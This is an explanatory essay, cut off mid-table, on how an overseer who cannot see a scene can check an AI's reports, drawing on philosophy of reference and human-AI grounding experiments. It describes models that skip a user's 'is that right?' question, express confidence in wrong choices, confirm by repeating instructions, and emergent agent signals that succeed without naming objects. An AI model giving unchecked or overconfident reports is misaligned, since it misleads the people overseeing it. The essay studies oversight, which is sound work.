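# Checking what an AI's statements refer to when the overseer cannot see the scene

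## What has to be checked when the scene is out of sight

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, rooms and camera feeds, often when they cannot look themselves. For example, a blind person may point a phone at a shelf, or an engineer may read a model's description of a video feed from another site. The *overseer* is the person, or sometimes another model, that must decide whether to accept an AI system's report. The *scene* is the image, place or event that the report is about. An overseer who cannot see the scene has little to go on but the words of the report. Philosophers of language have long studied how words refer to things, and psychologists have studied how two speakers make sure they mean the same thing, but both fields usually start from cases where the two parties can look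 at the thing together.

A pump room has two valves, one on the supply pipe and one on the drain, and a camera covers both. A model watches the feed and reports to an engineer in another building that "the left valve is closed." A mechanic is about to open the pump casing, which is safe only if the supply valve is closed. On the engineer's drawing of the room, the supply valve is on the left.

### Dependence, referent and truth

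Suppose the feed froze last night, and the model reports that the supply valve is closed because the maintenance log has an entry about closing the valves. The report is true, but the model would have written the same sentence if someone had opened the valve an hour ago. A report has *dependence on the scene* if it would have been different had the relevant part of the scene been different, and this report lacks it. The extreme case is a *mirage*, a confident description of an image that the model never received.

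Now suppose the feed works, but the camera faces the valves from the opposite side to the drawing. The drain valve is on the left in the picture, and the model correctly reports that the left valve is closed. The engineer, going by the drawing, takes this to mean the supply valve, which is open, and sends the mechanic in. The model's report was true, but the engineer got the *referent* wrong. The referent is the particular thing in the scene that a word or phrase picks out.

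In another case, the camera and the drawing agree, but the model misreads the handle. A lever across the pipe means the valve is closed and a lever along it means the valve is open, but the model has this backwards. The report is then false, even though it depends on the right valve and the engineer knows which valve it is about.

We can distinguish these failures with a little notation. Let $R(x)$ be the report the model gives when the supply valve is in position $x$ and everything else in the room stays the same. The report depends on the valve only if $R(\text{open}) \neq R(\text{closed})$, but to be true it only has to match the valve's actual position. The model that copies the log gives "closed" for both positions, so its report doesn't depend on the valve but is still true whenever the valve is closed. The model that reads levers backwards gives a report that depends entirely on the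 valve's position and is always false. Defining $x$ as the supply valve's position also assumes that the report refers to that valve. If the camera is on the wrong side, the report varies with the drain valve and stays the same however the supply valve moves.

A test for one property can leave the others untested. If the mechanic walks in and finds the supply valve closed, the model's statement was true of that valve this time, but the next one might still come from the log. If the engineer blacks out the feed and the model stops reporting, the report depends on the feed, but the test doesn't show which valve in the feed it depends on. If the engineer asks which valve the model means and it answers "the one next to the gauge", which fits the drawing, the model may still read the lever's position backwards, or may have learned about the gauge from the log.

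### Looking at the same thing

When the engineer and the mechanic are in the same room, they are rarely unsure which valve they are talking about. The mechanic puts a hand on one and asks "this one?", and the engineer says yes or points at the other. They have *shared attention* (psychologists also say joint attention), which means that both attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. Touching the valve also avoids words like "left", whose meaning can depend on where each person stands. People rely on shared attention so heavily that it has become a rule of thumb. According to In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?*, people who are physically together and attend to roughly the same part of their surroundings simply treat it as shared.

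Psychologists call what the two then share *common ground*: what both speakers take for granted and know that they both take for granted. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) described how speakers add to it, a process they called grounding. In philosophy and AI research, *grounding* also means the link between words and what they stand for, so *conversational grounding* is the safer name for the work that two speakers do to make sure they understood each other. On Clark and Brennan's account, an utterance is only a presentation until the partner gives evidence of having understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". It then becomes a contribution. The criterion is stricter when speakers are discussing a pump that is about to break than when they are gossiping. Speakers who looked only for signs of misunderstanding would accept a great deal with little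 justification. In practice, people look for positive evidence, such as an acknowledgement, a next turn that fits, or continued attention.

People use specific techniques to check what a reference means. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker with a photograph of a flower patch is asked about the colour of "this flower", points to one, and asks whether it is the right one before answering. Speakers also offer a second description to see whether their partner accepts it, as when one mentions a young gentleman from the park and the other asks whether that would be Joe Wright. They may also present the reference as a separate instalment. An expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump mentions the spout, "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", and waits for an "okay" before explaining where it goes.

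Some of these techniques need more than words. Speakers who are face to face have what Clark and Brennan call copresence, meaning they share the same physical surroundings, and visibility, meaning they can see each other. Speakers on the telephone have neither. People typing to each other from two terminals also can't hear each other, but they can reread the messages. An engineer who types to a model is in roughly this position, so pointing is impossible, but second descriptions and instalments can still be used.

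The novice's "okay" was useful because the novice could look over the parts and check whether any of them resembled the end of an oil can. When the model writes "the left one, next to the gauge", the engineer has only a drawing to check, and it may be out of date. Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing an utterance correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by it. An engineer can get every word right and still picture the wrong valve without noticing the mistake. Even when conversational grounding succeeds, it produces a mutual belief about what someone meant, so two people can agree on which valve they are discussing and both be wrong about the lever.

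A screen can give a distant overseer part of the view they would have on site. In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, Gergle (2004) describes shared visual spaces, in which people far apart view roughly the same objects at roughly the same time. Designers choose how the images are oriented, how often they refresh and how much detail they carry. In the pump room, a feed turned to match the drawing would have prevented the confusion over "left", and a visible refresh time would have shown that the picture was frozen.

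### The rabbit and the cow

If the philosopher W. V. Quine was right, even two people who see the same scene can fail to settle what a word refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells his thought experiment, in which a linguist tries to translate an unknown language using only what people do and say. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit", then tries the word as a question on other occasions and notes when the speaker assents. Suppose the speaker assents exactly when rabbits are present. "Gavagai" might still apply to whole rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to rabbit parts that are still attached to the rabbit, because the speaker would assent on the same occasions in each case. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it and a part of it. The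 linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but only after translating the words for "same" and "one", and a determined translator can always adjust those translations so that an odd reading of "gavagai" still fits.

Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. Not everyone accepts the argument. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) mentions proposed counterexamples from Evans and Fodor and attempts at repair such as Wright's. The engineer can ignore this dispute, because a mechanic who closes a valve also closes its present stage and its undetached parts. The linguist can see the rabbit, match the speaker's assent against it, rule out "white" and "animal" with a couple of well-chosen occasions, and then get on with translating, which Quine thought would be easy in practice. The engineer cannot do even this coarse matching, although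 the rival candidates in the pump room are two valves a metre apart, which anyone who could see the room and point could tell apart at once.

Quine also imagined a long-winged fly that is usually found near rabbits. A local who gets a poor look at an animal but sees the fly beside it may say "Gavagai" because of the fly. Similarly, a model might report that a valve is closed because an indicator lamp is off. Its report depends on the scene, but on the lamp rather than the valve, and an overseer who sees neither cannot tell this from the sentence.

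Donald Davidson, who took much from Quine, thought that a second observer does more than supply evidence about a referent. In *Externalisms*, he starts from the many causes of any belief about a cow, which include the cow, the light from it, the signals in the nerves, and everything earlier, back to the big bang. He argues that it takes two creatures to single out the cow as what the belief is about. Suppose one says "Cow" and the other says "Vache". The cow, which stands where their lines of sight cross, is a cause they share, while their nerve signals and even the photons that reach their eyes are different. Each must also observe how the other responds to the cow, just as two observing stations need a signal between them to triangulate. This interaction makes error possible, because if one keeps saying "Cow" at a fake cow and the other stops, each can notice the departure from the usual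 pattern. Davidson called the arrangement *triangulation*. *Triangulating Triangulation*, by James, quotes him comparing it to learning a word by having someone point, except that the exchange gives the word its content instead of passing on content that was already there.

Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, splits the task into a distance problem and an aspect problem. The distance problem is how far along the causal chain the referent lies, for example whether a word refers to the stimulation at the speaker's skin or to the cow that caused it. The aspect problem is what the word refers to at that distance, such as a table or only its colour, surface or shape. In Davidson's view, two lionesses that watch each other while hunting a gazelle can solve the distance problem at most. Solving the aspect problem takes two speakers who can disagree in words and resolve the disagreement.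 Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, thinks the common cause gives "minimal help" with fixing content. He also doubts that anyone needs a partner to find out about error. Someone who thinks they see a man on a hillside, then walks closer and finds a small withered tree, has discovered the mistake alone. A model with a movable camera might correct itself in the same way, but the engineer would still receive only the corrected sentence.

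A camera adds links to the causal chain. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* illustrates the distance problem with someone whose thought might be about the television set, the junction box at the edge of the yard, the television station, or events at a trouble spot in the Middle East. In the pump room, the chain runs from the valve through the lens and the image file to the model. If the engineer opens the same feed, the engineer and the model respond to a common cause, but the nearest one is the image file. If the feed were a looped recording from yesterday, they would agree completely, but about the valve as it was then. Only someone in the room can observe the valve without relying on the camera.

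Without the feed, the triangle's two remaining sides are the messages between the engineer and the model, and the model's own connection to the valve, if it has one. In an early essay that Ludwig quotes, Davidson compared a lone thinker to a man bolted to the ground, who knows an object's direction but not its distance. In this comparison, the engineer does not know the direction either.

Even so, the engineer's words still have meaning. Verheggen stresses that speakers don't need to triangulate on every kind of thing they can talk about, as long as their history leads back, directly or indirectly, to some occasions of triangulation. The engineer learned the word "valve" around valves, but that history doesn't determine which of two valves "the left valve" refers to this afternoon.

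### Whether the model's words refer at all

So far the discussion has assumed that the model's words refer to things, which some philosophers and language researchers deny. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) describes one of their reasons, which is that a language model trained on text has no contact with the world. It has never tasted, touched or smelled an apple, and it cannot sort apples from oranges. It has only the arrangement of symbols, which does not determine what the symbols stand for. On this view, the model's sentences resemble meaningful ones in the way that a trail of ants might happen to resemble English writing in the sand.

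Mandelkern and Linzen answer with externalism about reference, the position that a word gets its referent from its history in a community of speakers. Their example is Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. They add the philosopher Hilary Putnam's case of someone who cannot tell elms from beeches, and has perhaps never encountered either, but still says something false by calling an elm a beech. If people can refer to things they have never encountered or cannot tell apart, the same limitations are no special objection to models. A model learns from text by people whose use of "Peano" leads back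 to Peano, and this may be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to him too.

Mandelkern and Linzen say only that a model's words may refer. They claim to have undermined one argument against reference, and they leave the positive case unfinished. That case depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, and their evidence is that models converse in apparently ordinary ways. A sceptic can reply that a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use a word as the community does, and that a model intends nothing, perhaps because it lacks consciousness or goals of its own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave that open. They also set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

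If Luke can refer to Peano, whom he never met, then reference does not require contact with the referent, and the plain argument from missing contact seems to fail. Davidson's theory gives the sceptic a better argument. Luke has spent his life looking at things with other people and talking about them, while a model trained only on text has never done so with anything. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a text screen as his only link to the outside, and has become an apparently competent user of it. They expect most people to grant that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". A strict Davidsonian would have to disagree, and it is hard to see what further evidence would change either side's mind. A vision-language model is better placed than Izzy because it receives images. But it may have processed millions of images and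 still have no contact with this valve today, because the feed is frozen.

The engineer does not have to wait for philosophers to settle whether a model's words refer. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, and "valve" in the report refers to valves, the engineer has learned almost nothing about the pump room. Luke's word referred even though his sentence was false and he had no access to the man it was about. In the same way, "valve" could refer to valves in a report that was copied from the log or based on reading the lever backwards. Nor would the engineer know which valve the report was about. Mandelkern and Linzen do explain how to find out, without appeal to intentions, whether "kiwi" in a model's sentence means the fruit or the bird. One can use the model's internal representation of the word, the probabilities it assigns to related words, or the neighbouring sentences. These methods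 separate two senses of a word, but the supply valve and the drain valve are valves in the same sense.

Suppose instead that the sceptics are right and the model's words refer to nothing. The engineer can then treat the sentence like the needle of a pressure gauge, which also refers to nothing. Before sending in a mechanic because of a gauge reading, the engineer would still want to know whether the gauge responds to pressure, which pipe it is on, and whether the reading is correct.

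## A puzzle solved with and without a common view

Unlike a gauge, a model can answer questions, so an engineer who is unsure which valve a report refers to can ask for *clarification*. If the answer shows that the engineer had the wrong valve in mind, either side can correct the mistake, which is called a *repair*. In an example from Clark and Brennan, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Her first reply shows Alan that she has not understood him. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe the same process for references to objects, as when a listener asks "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?"

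Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, review experiments in which human pairs lost part of their shared view and made up for it by describing things in more detail and asking for clarification more often. If people and AI systems did the same, an overseer could learn some of what they cannot see by asking questions. Poelitz and colleagues built a test to find out whether people and AI systems do this.

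### Four pieces out of twenty-four

In the test, a person and an AI system solve puzzles together by text chat. One of them, the Helper, sees a target pattern made of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many similar, and must build the pattern without seeing it. The Helper cannot see the 24 pieces, so a description that seems precise to the Helper may fit several of them. After a practice puzzle, each pair solves four more. The same pieces return in new arrangements, so a pair can agree on names for them and reuse those.

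Poelitz and colleagues recruited 40 people and paired each with GPT-4.1, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Twenty of the pairs had a shared view, in which the Helper received a snapshot of the board each time the Worker reported a move. The other twenty had only the chat. In each group, ten people played the Helper and ten played the Worker. A human Helper without snapshots is in much the same position as the engineer. The Helper knows what should be on the board, as the engineer knows from the drawing where the supply valve should be, but must rely on the AI's messages to learn what is actually there.

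A puzzle counted as solved only if the final board matched the target exactly. Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles (χ²(1) = 11.57, p < 0.001), and neither group improved from one puzzle to the next.

To see how the pairs dealt with misunderstandings, Poelitz and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, sort the messages into presentations of a reference, clarifications, repairs and acceptances. Pairs without a shared view made significantly fewer clarifications and repairs, though the researchers had expected more. This held for both the AI Worker's messages (U = 612.5, p < 0.01) and the human Helper's (U = 433.0, p < 0.0001). Acceptances such as "done" and "ok" took up most of the conversation instead. The total word count was about the same with and without the view (p = 0.65).

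The likely explanation is that people and models ask questions when something looks wrong. A Helper who sees a striped piece where the spiral should be will object at once. Without the snapshot, the Helper reads only that the Worker has placed the piece, and so has no reason to object. Pairs without the snapshot therefore had less to prompt questions, even though they had more need to ask them.

Without a view, the human Helpers did tend to write very specific instructions, with coordinates and identifiers. One described a spiral that ran clockwise from the centre of the tile, then gave its row and column. Some also adopted the AI Worker's ID numbers for its pieces, writing messages like "put ID0 on 0,0". Each ID number belongs to only one piece, but a Helper who can't see the pieces must rely on the AI to identify it. If the AI matched "the spiral" to the wrong number in one puzzle, using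 that number again repeats the mistake. A valve's tag number would be more useful to the engineer if it were also printed on the drawing, because the engineer could then identify the valve without relying on the model.

### How a referent gets lost

In one exchange from the study, the AI was the Helper and could not see the board. It told the person to put a beige piece with a criss-cross diamond pattern in the top right corner, next to the pink spiral piece. When the person asked, "is that right?", the AI replied that it could not see their progress and went straight on, telling them to put a light pink piece with wavy lines directly below the pink spiral.

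The AI's first message used the pink spiral as a landmark, so it relied on the person having already put the right spiral in the right place. The set of 24 contains two pink spirals, one clockwise and one counter-clockwise. If the person had picked the wrong one, the instruction about the beige piece would not have revealed the mistake, since that piece goes next to "the pink spiral" either way.

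The AI was correct that it couldn't see the board, but it could have responded to the person's question by asking them to describe the pieces on it, including which way the spiral turned. Instead, it gave another instruction using the same landmark, without addressing the piece or the position the person had asked about. A person who asks whether something is right and gets another instruction will probably assume that it was, and each new piece then depends on a spiral that nobody has checked.

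The AI also lost corrections that people had already made. In an exchange with a shared view, a human Helper asked for the cream piece with horizontal lines, saw how the AI Worker had placed it, and told the AI to rotate it by 90 degrees. When the Helper asked for the same piece in the next puzzle, the AI placed it as it had the first time and needed the same correction. Fixing this took one extra message because the Helper had a snapshot of the board. Without the snapshot, the piece would probably have stayed as it was. Similarly, an engineer might tell a model on Monday that "left" should mean left on the drawing, and on Tuesday receive a report that again uses the camera's left. The engineer would have no reason to suspect the error, having corrected it the day before.

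Human Workers with a shared view asked fewer clarification questions as the puzzles went on. In a human pair, this would suggest that the two understood each other better. But the AI Helper kept making repairs at a high rate, so Poelitz and colleagues doubt that understanding had improved. They suspect the Workers asked fewer questions because the Helper did not build on them.

Poelitz and colleagues tested one model with one set of prompts and warn that other models may behave differently. Their follow-up also covered the newer models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

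### Whether the Worker knows that it is guessing

The AI Worker rarely signaled that it was unsure which piece the Helper meant. It might have had no information about its own uncertainty, or had some and not passed it on. To tell these apart, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, went back to the recorded games. For each instruction, they gave the model the same conversation, board and pieces in a separate request and asked how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the Helper meant. The model's answer did not affect which piece it placed.

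They summarised each answer by its entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to piece $i$. If the model puts all its probability on one piece, $H$ is 0. If the Helper asks for "the pink spiral" and the model divides its probability equally between the two pink spirals, $H$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all 24 pieces, $H$ is $\ln 24$, or about 3.18.

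GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. When asked, it gave the piece it had chosen a 55% chance of being right on average, so its stated confidence was about right overall. The probabilities with which it generated the piece numbers averaged 97%, which was much too high. Its stated confidence was less useful for finding individual mistakes. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong placement, the correct one had the higher stated confidence about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

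The uncertainty a model reported also depended on the source of the difficulty. Poelitz and colleagues rewrote the instructions in steps, from a full description with a piece number down to "Place the next piece." With each vaguer step, GPT-4.1 lost about 21 percentage points of accuracy and reported more uncertainty, with its entropy rising by about 0.31. They then kept the instruction fixed and added similar pieces to the board. When GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were given the boards as pictures, they lost between 12 and 16 points of accuracy per step, but their entropy rose by only about 0.06. The models had often moved most of their probability from the right piece to a single wrong one instead of dividing it among the similar pieces, so they were nearly as confident as before.

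This is a problem for the engineer because "the left valve" is not vaguely worded, but the pump room has two similar valves. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, found the same weakness in a different task. They showed five models pictures of rooms with Japanese instructions to a household robot, and asked whether each instruction was ambiguous. The best model, Qwen3-VL, recognised as ambiguous 97% of the instructions with an unclear pronoun and all of those that left out the object, but only 33% of those like "pass me the mug" when the picture showed several mugs.

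A model that does not detect a second candidate is unlikely to ask about it. In replays of the puzzle conversations, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Only GPT-5 asked noticeably more often where a question was needed. GPT-5 asked on 22% of the instructions that the original Worker had got wrong and on 11% of those the Worker had got right.

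### What helps the person who cannot see the board

Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether better messages from the Worker would help the human. They showed 210 people recorded conversations from games without a shared view. Each person saw the target pattern, as the Helper had, and read the conversation up to one of the Worker's messages about a placement. They then chose to accept the placement, have it undone, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only 36% of these placements were correct. Different groups received different messages about the same placements.

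| What the person received | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an accurate description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The message, the description, and a doubt added to about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The message, the description, and a doubt added when the model's own entropy was high | 60% | 50% |
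| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who had only the original message could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all. Those messages often just repeated the Helper's words. If the Helper asks for a pink spiral and the Worker reports placing the pink spiral, the report is the same whichever spiral is on the board.

An accurate description helped because people could compare it with the target pattern. Someone who wants a clockwise spiral and reads that the Worker placed a counter-clockwise one can catch the mistake without seeing the board. But the added descriptions always matched the piece on the board. A model that confuses the two directions would describe the wrong spiral as the one the Helper wanted. In the pump room, asking the model to describe the valve's surroundings would expose the confusion over "left" if the model described them correctly.

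Expressions of doubt helped most when Poelitz and colleagues used the correct answers to decide where to put them. People then did about as well as those who saw the board. No working system could do this, since it would need the correct answers in advance. When the researchers used the model's entropy instead, 13 of the 42 placements marked with doubt were correct, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong placements not marked with doubt rose from 56% to 62%. This rise is small and may be chance, but it is plausible, because when some of a model's statements express doubt, people may take the rest as more reliable than they are.

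### Models compared with human pairs

Every pair in the puzzle study included an AI, so it can't show how two people would have done. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all the combinations of people and large vision-language models (LVLMs). A director described 12 pictures of baskets in a given order, and a matcher picked them out of a larger set. Baskets are a good test because most have no obvious name. The 89 pairs played four rounds with the same baskets. The AI was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off.

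Human pairs matched 80% of the baskets in the first round and over 90% in the fourth. Two copies of GPT-5.2 began at 92% but fell to 77%. When the AI directed a human matcher, accuracy began at 85% and dropped by about 15 points per round. After the first round the AI sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding details to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers tried asking questions and gave up, much like the human Workers in the puzzle study.

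The AI matchers confirmed constantly, usually by repeating the director's whole description, but sometimes still picked the wrong basket. A human matcher who wrote "got it" gave the director better evidence in fewer words. An overseer should give very little weight to a long confirmation that repeats the question.

People in the experiment also shortened their descriptions. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket after discussing several proposals in the first two rounds. A short name is evidence of understanding because it works only if both partners remember what it stands for. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, tested whether models would also shorten their descriptions. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 stayed wordy when told only to be concise but informative. GPT-5.5 produced names like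 "bunny red eye" when explicitly told to use very few words in later rounds, and still matched 97.5% of the baskets in the last round. A short shared name from a model may therefore show only that someone told it to be brief.

Accuracy stayed high in all of these sessions, even where the models were wordy. The models could look back at the pictures from earlier rounds, which GPT-5.2 could not do in the first experiment. The earlier decline may therefore have had as much to do with the lack of access to earlier pictures as with how the model communicates.

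Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, put eight models in the matcher's role and varied how much they had to find out by asking. The pictures showed dogs, baskets and abstract figures. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 6.8 points below human matchers overall, even counting only its best condition for each set of pictures. It was right 87.5% of the time when a person gave it a full description and it could not ask questions, but only 56.7% of the time when it had no description and had to identify the target through yes-or-no questions. All eight models did worst in that condition, although they asked the most questions there. The models changed an earlier choice in fewer than 2% of cases.

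### Reading someone else's conversation

Overseers often read a conversation after it has ended. The engineer might open a log of messages between the model and the mechanic, or between two models. In 1989 the psychologists Schober and Clark tested how well people understand a conversation they only overhear. A director and a matcher talked while the matcher arranged a set of figures, and a third person listened and tried to arrange the same set. The overhearers heard the same words as the matchers but placed fewer figures correctly. The overhearers improved over the rounds, and those who listened from the start did better than those who joined late.

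As Zeng, Li and colleagues summarise the explanation, the matchers could work out the meaning with the director, but the overhearers could not. A puzzled matcher stops the director and gets a better description. Once the matcher is satisfied, the director moves on, even if the overhearer is still unsure. Clark and Krych (2004) object that standard theories of speaking don't account for a speaker who watches the listener and adjusts in response. These adjustments fit the descriptions in a conversation to the person who asked for them. One human pair in the basket experiment referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". The matcher knew which basket that was, but someone who read only that round could not tell.

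An overseer who reads a transcript is in the overhearer's position, but has less to check the descriptions against. Schober and Clark's overhearers could see the figures and compare each description with the candidates. The engineer has a drawing, which may not show what the model is describing. The 210 people who judged the puzzle conversations were also close to being overhearers. They took the Helper's place, but another person had written the Helper's messages, and they got no reply to their choices. They knew the target, but this did not help them with the original messages.

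Giving the task to a model does not solve the problem. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) had models read transcripts of human pairs in which every matcher scored 100% in every round. According to Zeng, Li and colleagues, the models did much worse than Schober and Clark's human overhearers and did not improve as they read more rounds.

Being able to interrupt should help a human overseer, who is then no longer only an overhearer, but how much it helps depends on whether the overseer notices a reason to ask. People who saw only the Worker's original messages accepted in 77% of their responses and asked for an explanation in 7%, though nearly two thirds of the placements were wrong. The human Helpers in the live games could interrupt at any time, but they seldom did when they couldn't see the board. An engineer who decides in advance to ask about every valve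 before a mechanic touches it would not have to rely on noticing that something seems wrong.

Letting a model acting as overseer ask questions made little difference. Wang and Rambow gave eight models the same full descriptions with and without the chance to ask questions. Seven did better when they could ask, but none gained more than about four points on average. Reasoning made the questions more useful. On the abstract figures, GPT-5.4 rose from 52% to 61% when it could ask questions and used high reasoning effort, but high effort did not help when it could not ask.

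The overseer also has to ask questions whose answers they can check. "Are you sure it is the left valve?" invites the model to repeat itself. "What is the valve's pipe connected to?" is better, because the engineer can check the answer against the drawing. If the model says the pipe runs to the drain, the engineer finds the mix-up before the mechanic opens the casing. If it says the pipe comes from the supply tank, the engineer knows which valve the model means, but not whether the model is looking at that valve.

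## Artificial agents whose signals work but do not name objects

An engineer who cannot check a model's descriptions might judge them by their results. Suppose one model watches the valves and sends short messages to a second model, which runs the pump. If the pump runs for a year without a fault, the engineer may conclude that the messages mean what they appear to mean. Researchers have tested this kind of inference on artificial agents because they could compare the agents' signals with the pictures the agents were shown.

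### The referential game

The tests use a *referential game*, a descendant of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two small neural networks play it in rounds like this:

1. The program draws pictures of two different kinds of object and marks one picture as the target.
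2. The sender sees both pictures, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary.
3. The receiver sees the same two pictures in random order, along with the symbol, and picks one.
4. If the receiver picked the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

The symbols meant nothing at first, and training changed the two networks only to help them win more rounds. The pictures showed 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. A separate network that could already recognise objects turned each picture into a list of numbers, which the agents received instead of raw pixels. Lazaridou and colleagues hoped that the symbols would come to stand for kinds of object, as many human words do, so that people could eventually join the game.

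The better of Lazaridou and colleagues' two sender designs won essentially every test round. To find out what its symbols stood for, they grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each, and compared the groups with 20 broad categories such as mammals and weapons. In one run with 100 symbols available, 41% of the objects belonged to the majority category of their group, 23 points above chance. In a second version of the game, the two agents saw different pictures of the same kinds of object, for example a Chihuahua for the sender and a Boston terrier for the receiver, so they couldn't rely on the details of one picture. The figure rose to 45%, but its margin over chance fell to 21 points, so the improvement is doubtful. Lazaridou and colleagues nevertheless thought that the symbols captured general properties of the objects. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language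 Learning* (2016), which reported pilot experiments, had more cautiously warned that successful signals might not match the meanings of human words.

With the simpler sender design, the agents won 99% of rounds even though the sender used only two of its symbols. The two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. But if each symbol only named one of two kinds, the agents could win at most 75% of rounds, because at least half of all random pairs would contain two objects of the same kind and the receiver would have to guess. To do better with two symbols, the sender has to compare the two pictures.

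### A signal for the brighter corner

Suppose the sender uses symbol A when the target's top-left corner is brighter than the other picture's, and B when it is darker. The receiver picks the picture with the brighter corner when it gets A and the other picture when it gets B. There are two pictures of dogs, with corner brightness 0.8 and 0.3, and two of cats, with 0.6 and 0.1. Each round shows one dog and one cat.

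| Dog's corner | Cat's corner | Symbol if the dog is the target | Symbol if the cat is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | A | B |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | A | B |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | B | A |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | A | B |

The agents win all eight rounds, but neither symbol has anything to do with animals. The second dog gets a different symbol depending on which cat appears beside it. An outsider could still decide that A means "dog" and B means "cat", since that reading fits six of the rounds, and dismiss the other two as noise.

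Quine's rival readings of "gavagai" fit the same occasions, but we can test whether the agents' signal means "dog" or "brighter corner" by changing the pictures. If we replace the animals with random dots, one corner will still be brighter than the other, and the agents will keep winning.

### The same agents on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, ran this kind of test. They rebuilt both versions of Lazaridou's game and trained each from 100 random starting points. They first asked whether the agents' internal representations of the pictures still resembled the input. They calculated how similar every pair in a large set of pictures was in the sender's representation, in the receiver's representation and in the input, and then correlated the lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 means two representations rank all the pairs in the same order, and 0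 means their rankings are unrelated.

The researchers expected the sender's and receiver's representations to converge with each other and with the input, because the input came from a network trained to recognise objects and already separated the kinds well. In the game with identical pictures, the sender and receiver did converge, with a similarity score of 0.98, but each scored only 0.33 against the input. In the 4 runs where the agents failed to communicate, the sender stayed closer to the input, at 0.58. In the game with different pictures, the agents scored 0.90 with each other and 0.40 and 0.37 with the input. Only 19 of the 100 runs of that game succeeded.

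Pictures of the same kind became less alike in the agents' representations. This rules out a harmless explanation for the changed representations, that the agents kept the concept of a dog but stopped distinguishing one dog from another because they never had to. That would have made pictures of the same kind more alike. Two pictures of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's representation, while pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

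Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents random numbers in place of the picture data. Agents trained on identical pictures won 95% of these rounds, where guessing would win 50%. Agents trained on different pictures won 87%, slightly more than the 83% they won in the game they had trained on.

The noise result alone doesn't prove that the agents ignored the objects. A sender that rated each picture for how dog-like it was would give two noise images slightly different ratings, and the agents could win by comparing those ratings. The avocados and the telephone make this unlikely, because such a sender should keep pictures of the same kind together. Together, the two tests support Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents were comparing low-level features that people can't easily identify.

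### Attempts to make the signals name things

As one remedy, Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender spend half of its training naming objects from a set of 100 human labels, and the game then used symbols tied to those labels. On new pictures, which mostly showed none of the 100 labelled objects, people who saw the word and both pictures found the target 68% of the time. All ten people who got the word "dolphin" correctly chose a picture of a stretch of sea, because they could see that the other picture fitted worse. An overseer who could not see the pictures would have believed that there was a dolphin.

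In *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, Mihai and Hare (2019) tried to do without labels by making the game harder. The receiver had to find the target among 127 other pictures. The agents could still win by *hashing*, or computing from the pixels a short code that identifies a picture without describing it. To detect this, Mihai and Hare looked at how the receiver ranked all the pictures after reading a message. Pictures of the same kind of object as the target have an average rank of about 60 if the message is a pure hash, and about 7 if it fully conveys the kind of object.

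Mihai and Hare's longer study, *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), compared several changes to the game for agents that learned to see from scratch.

| Change to the game | Rounds won | Average rank of pictures of the target's kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 57 |
| Noise added to the sender's picture | 94% | 57 |
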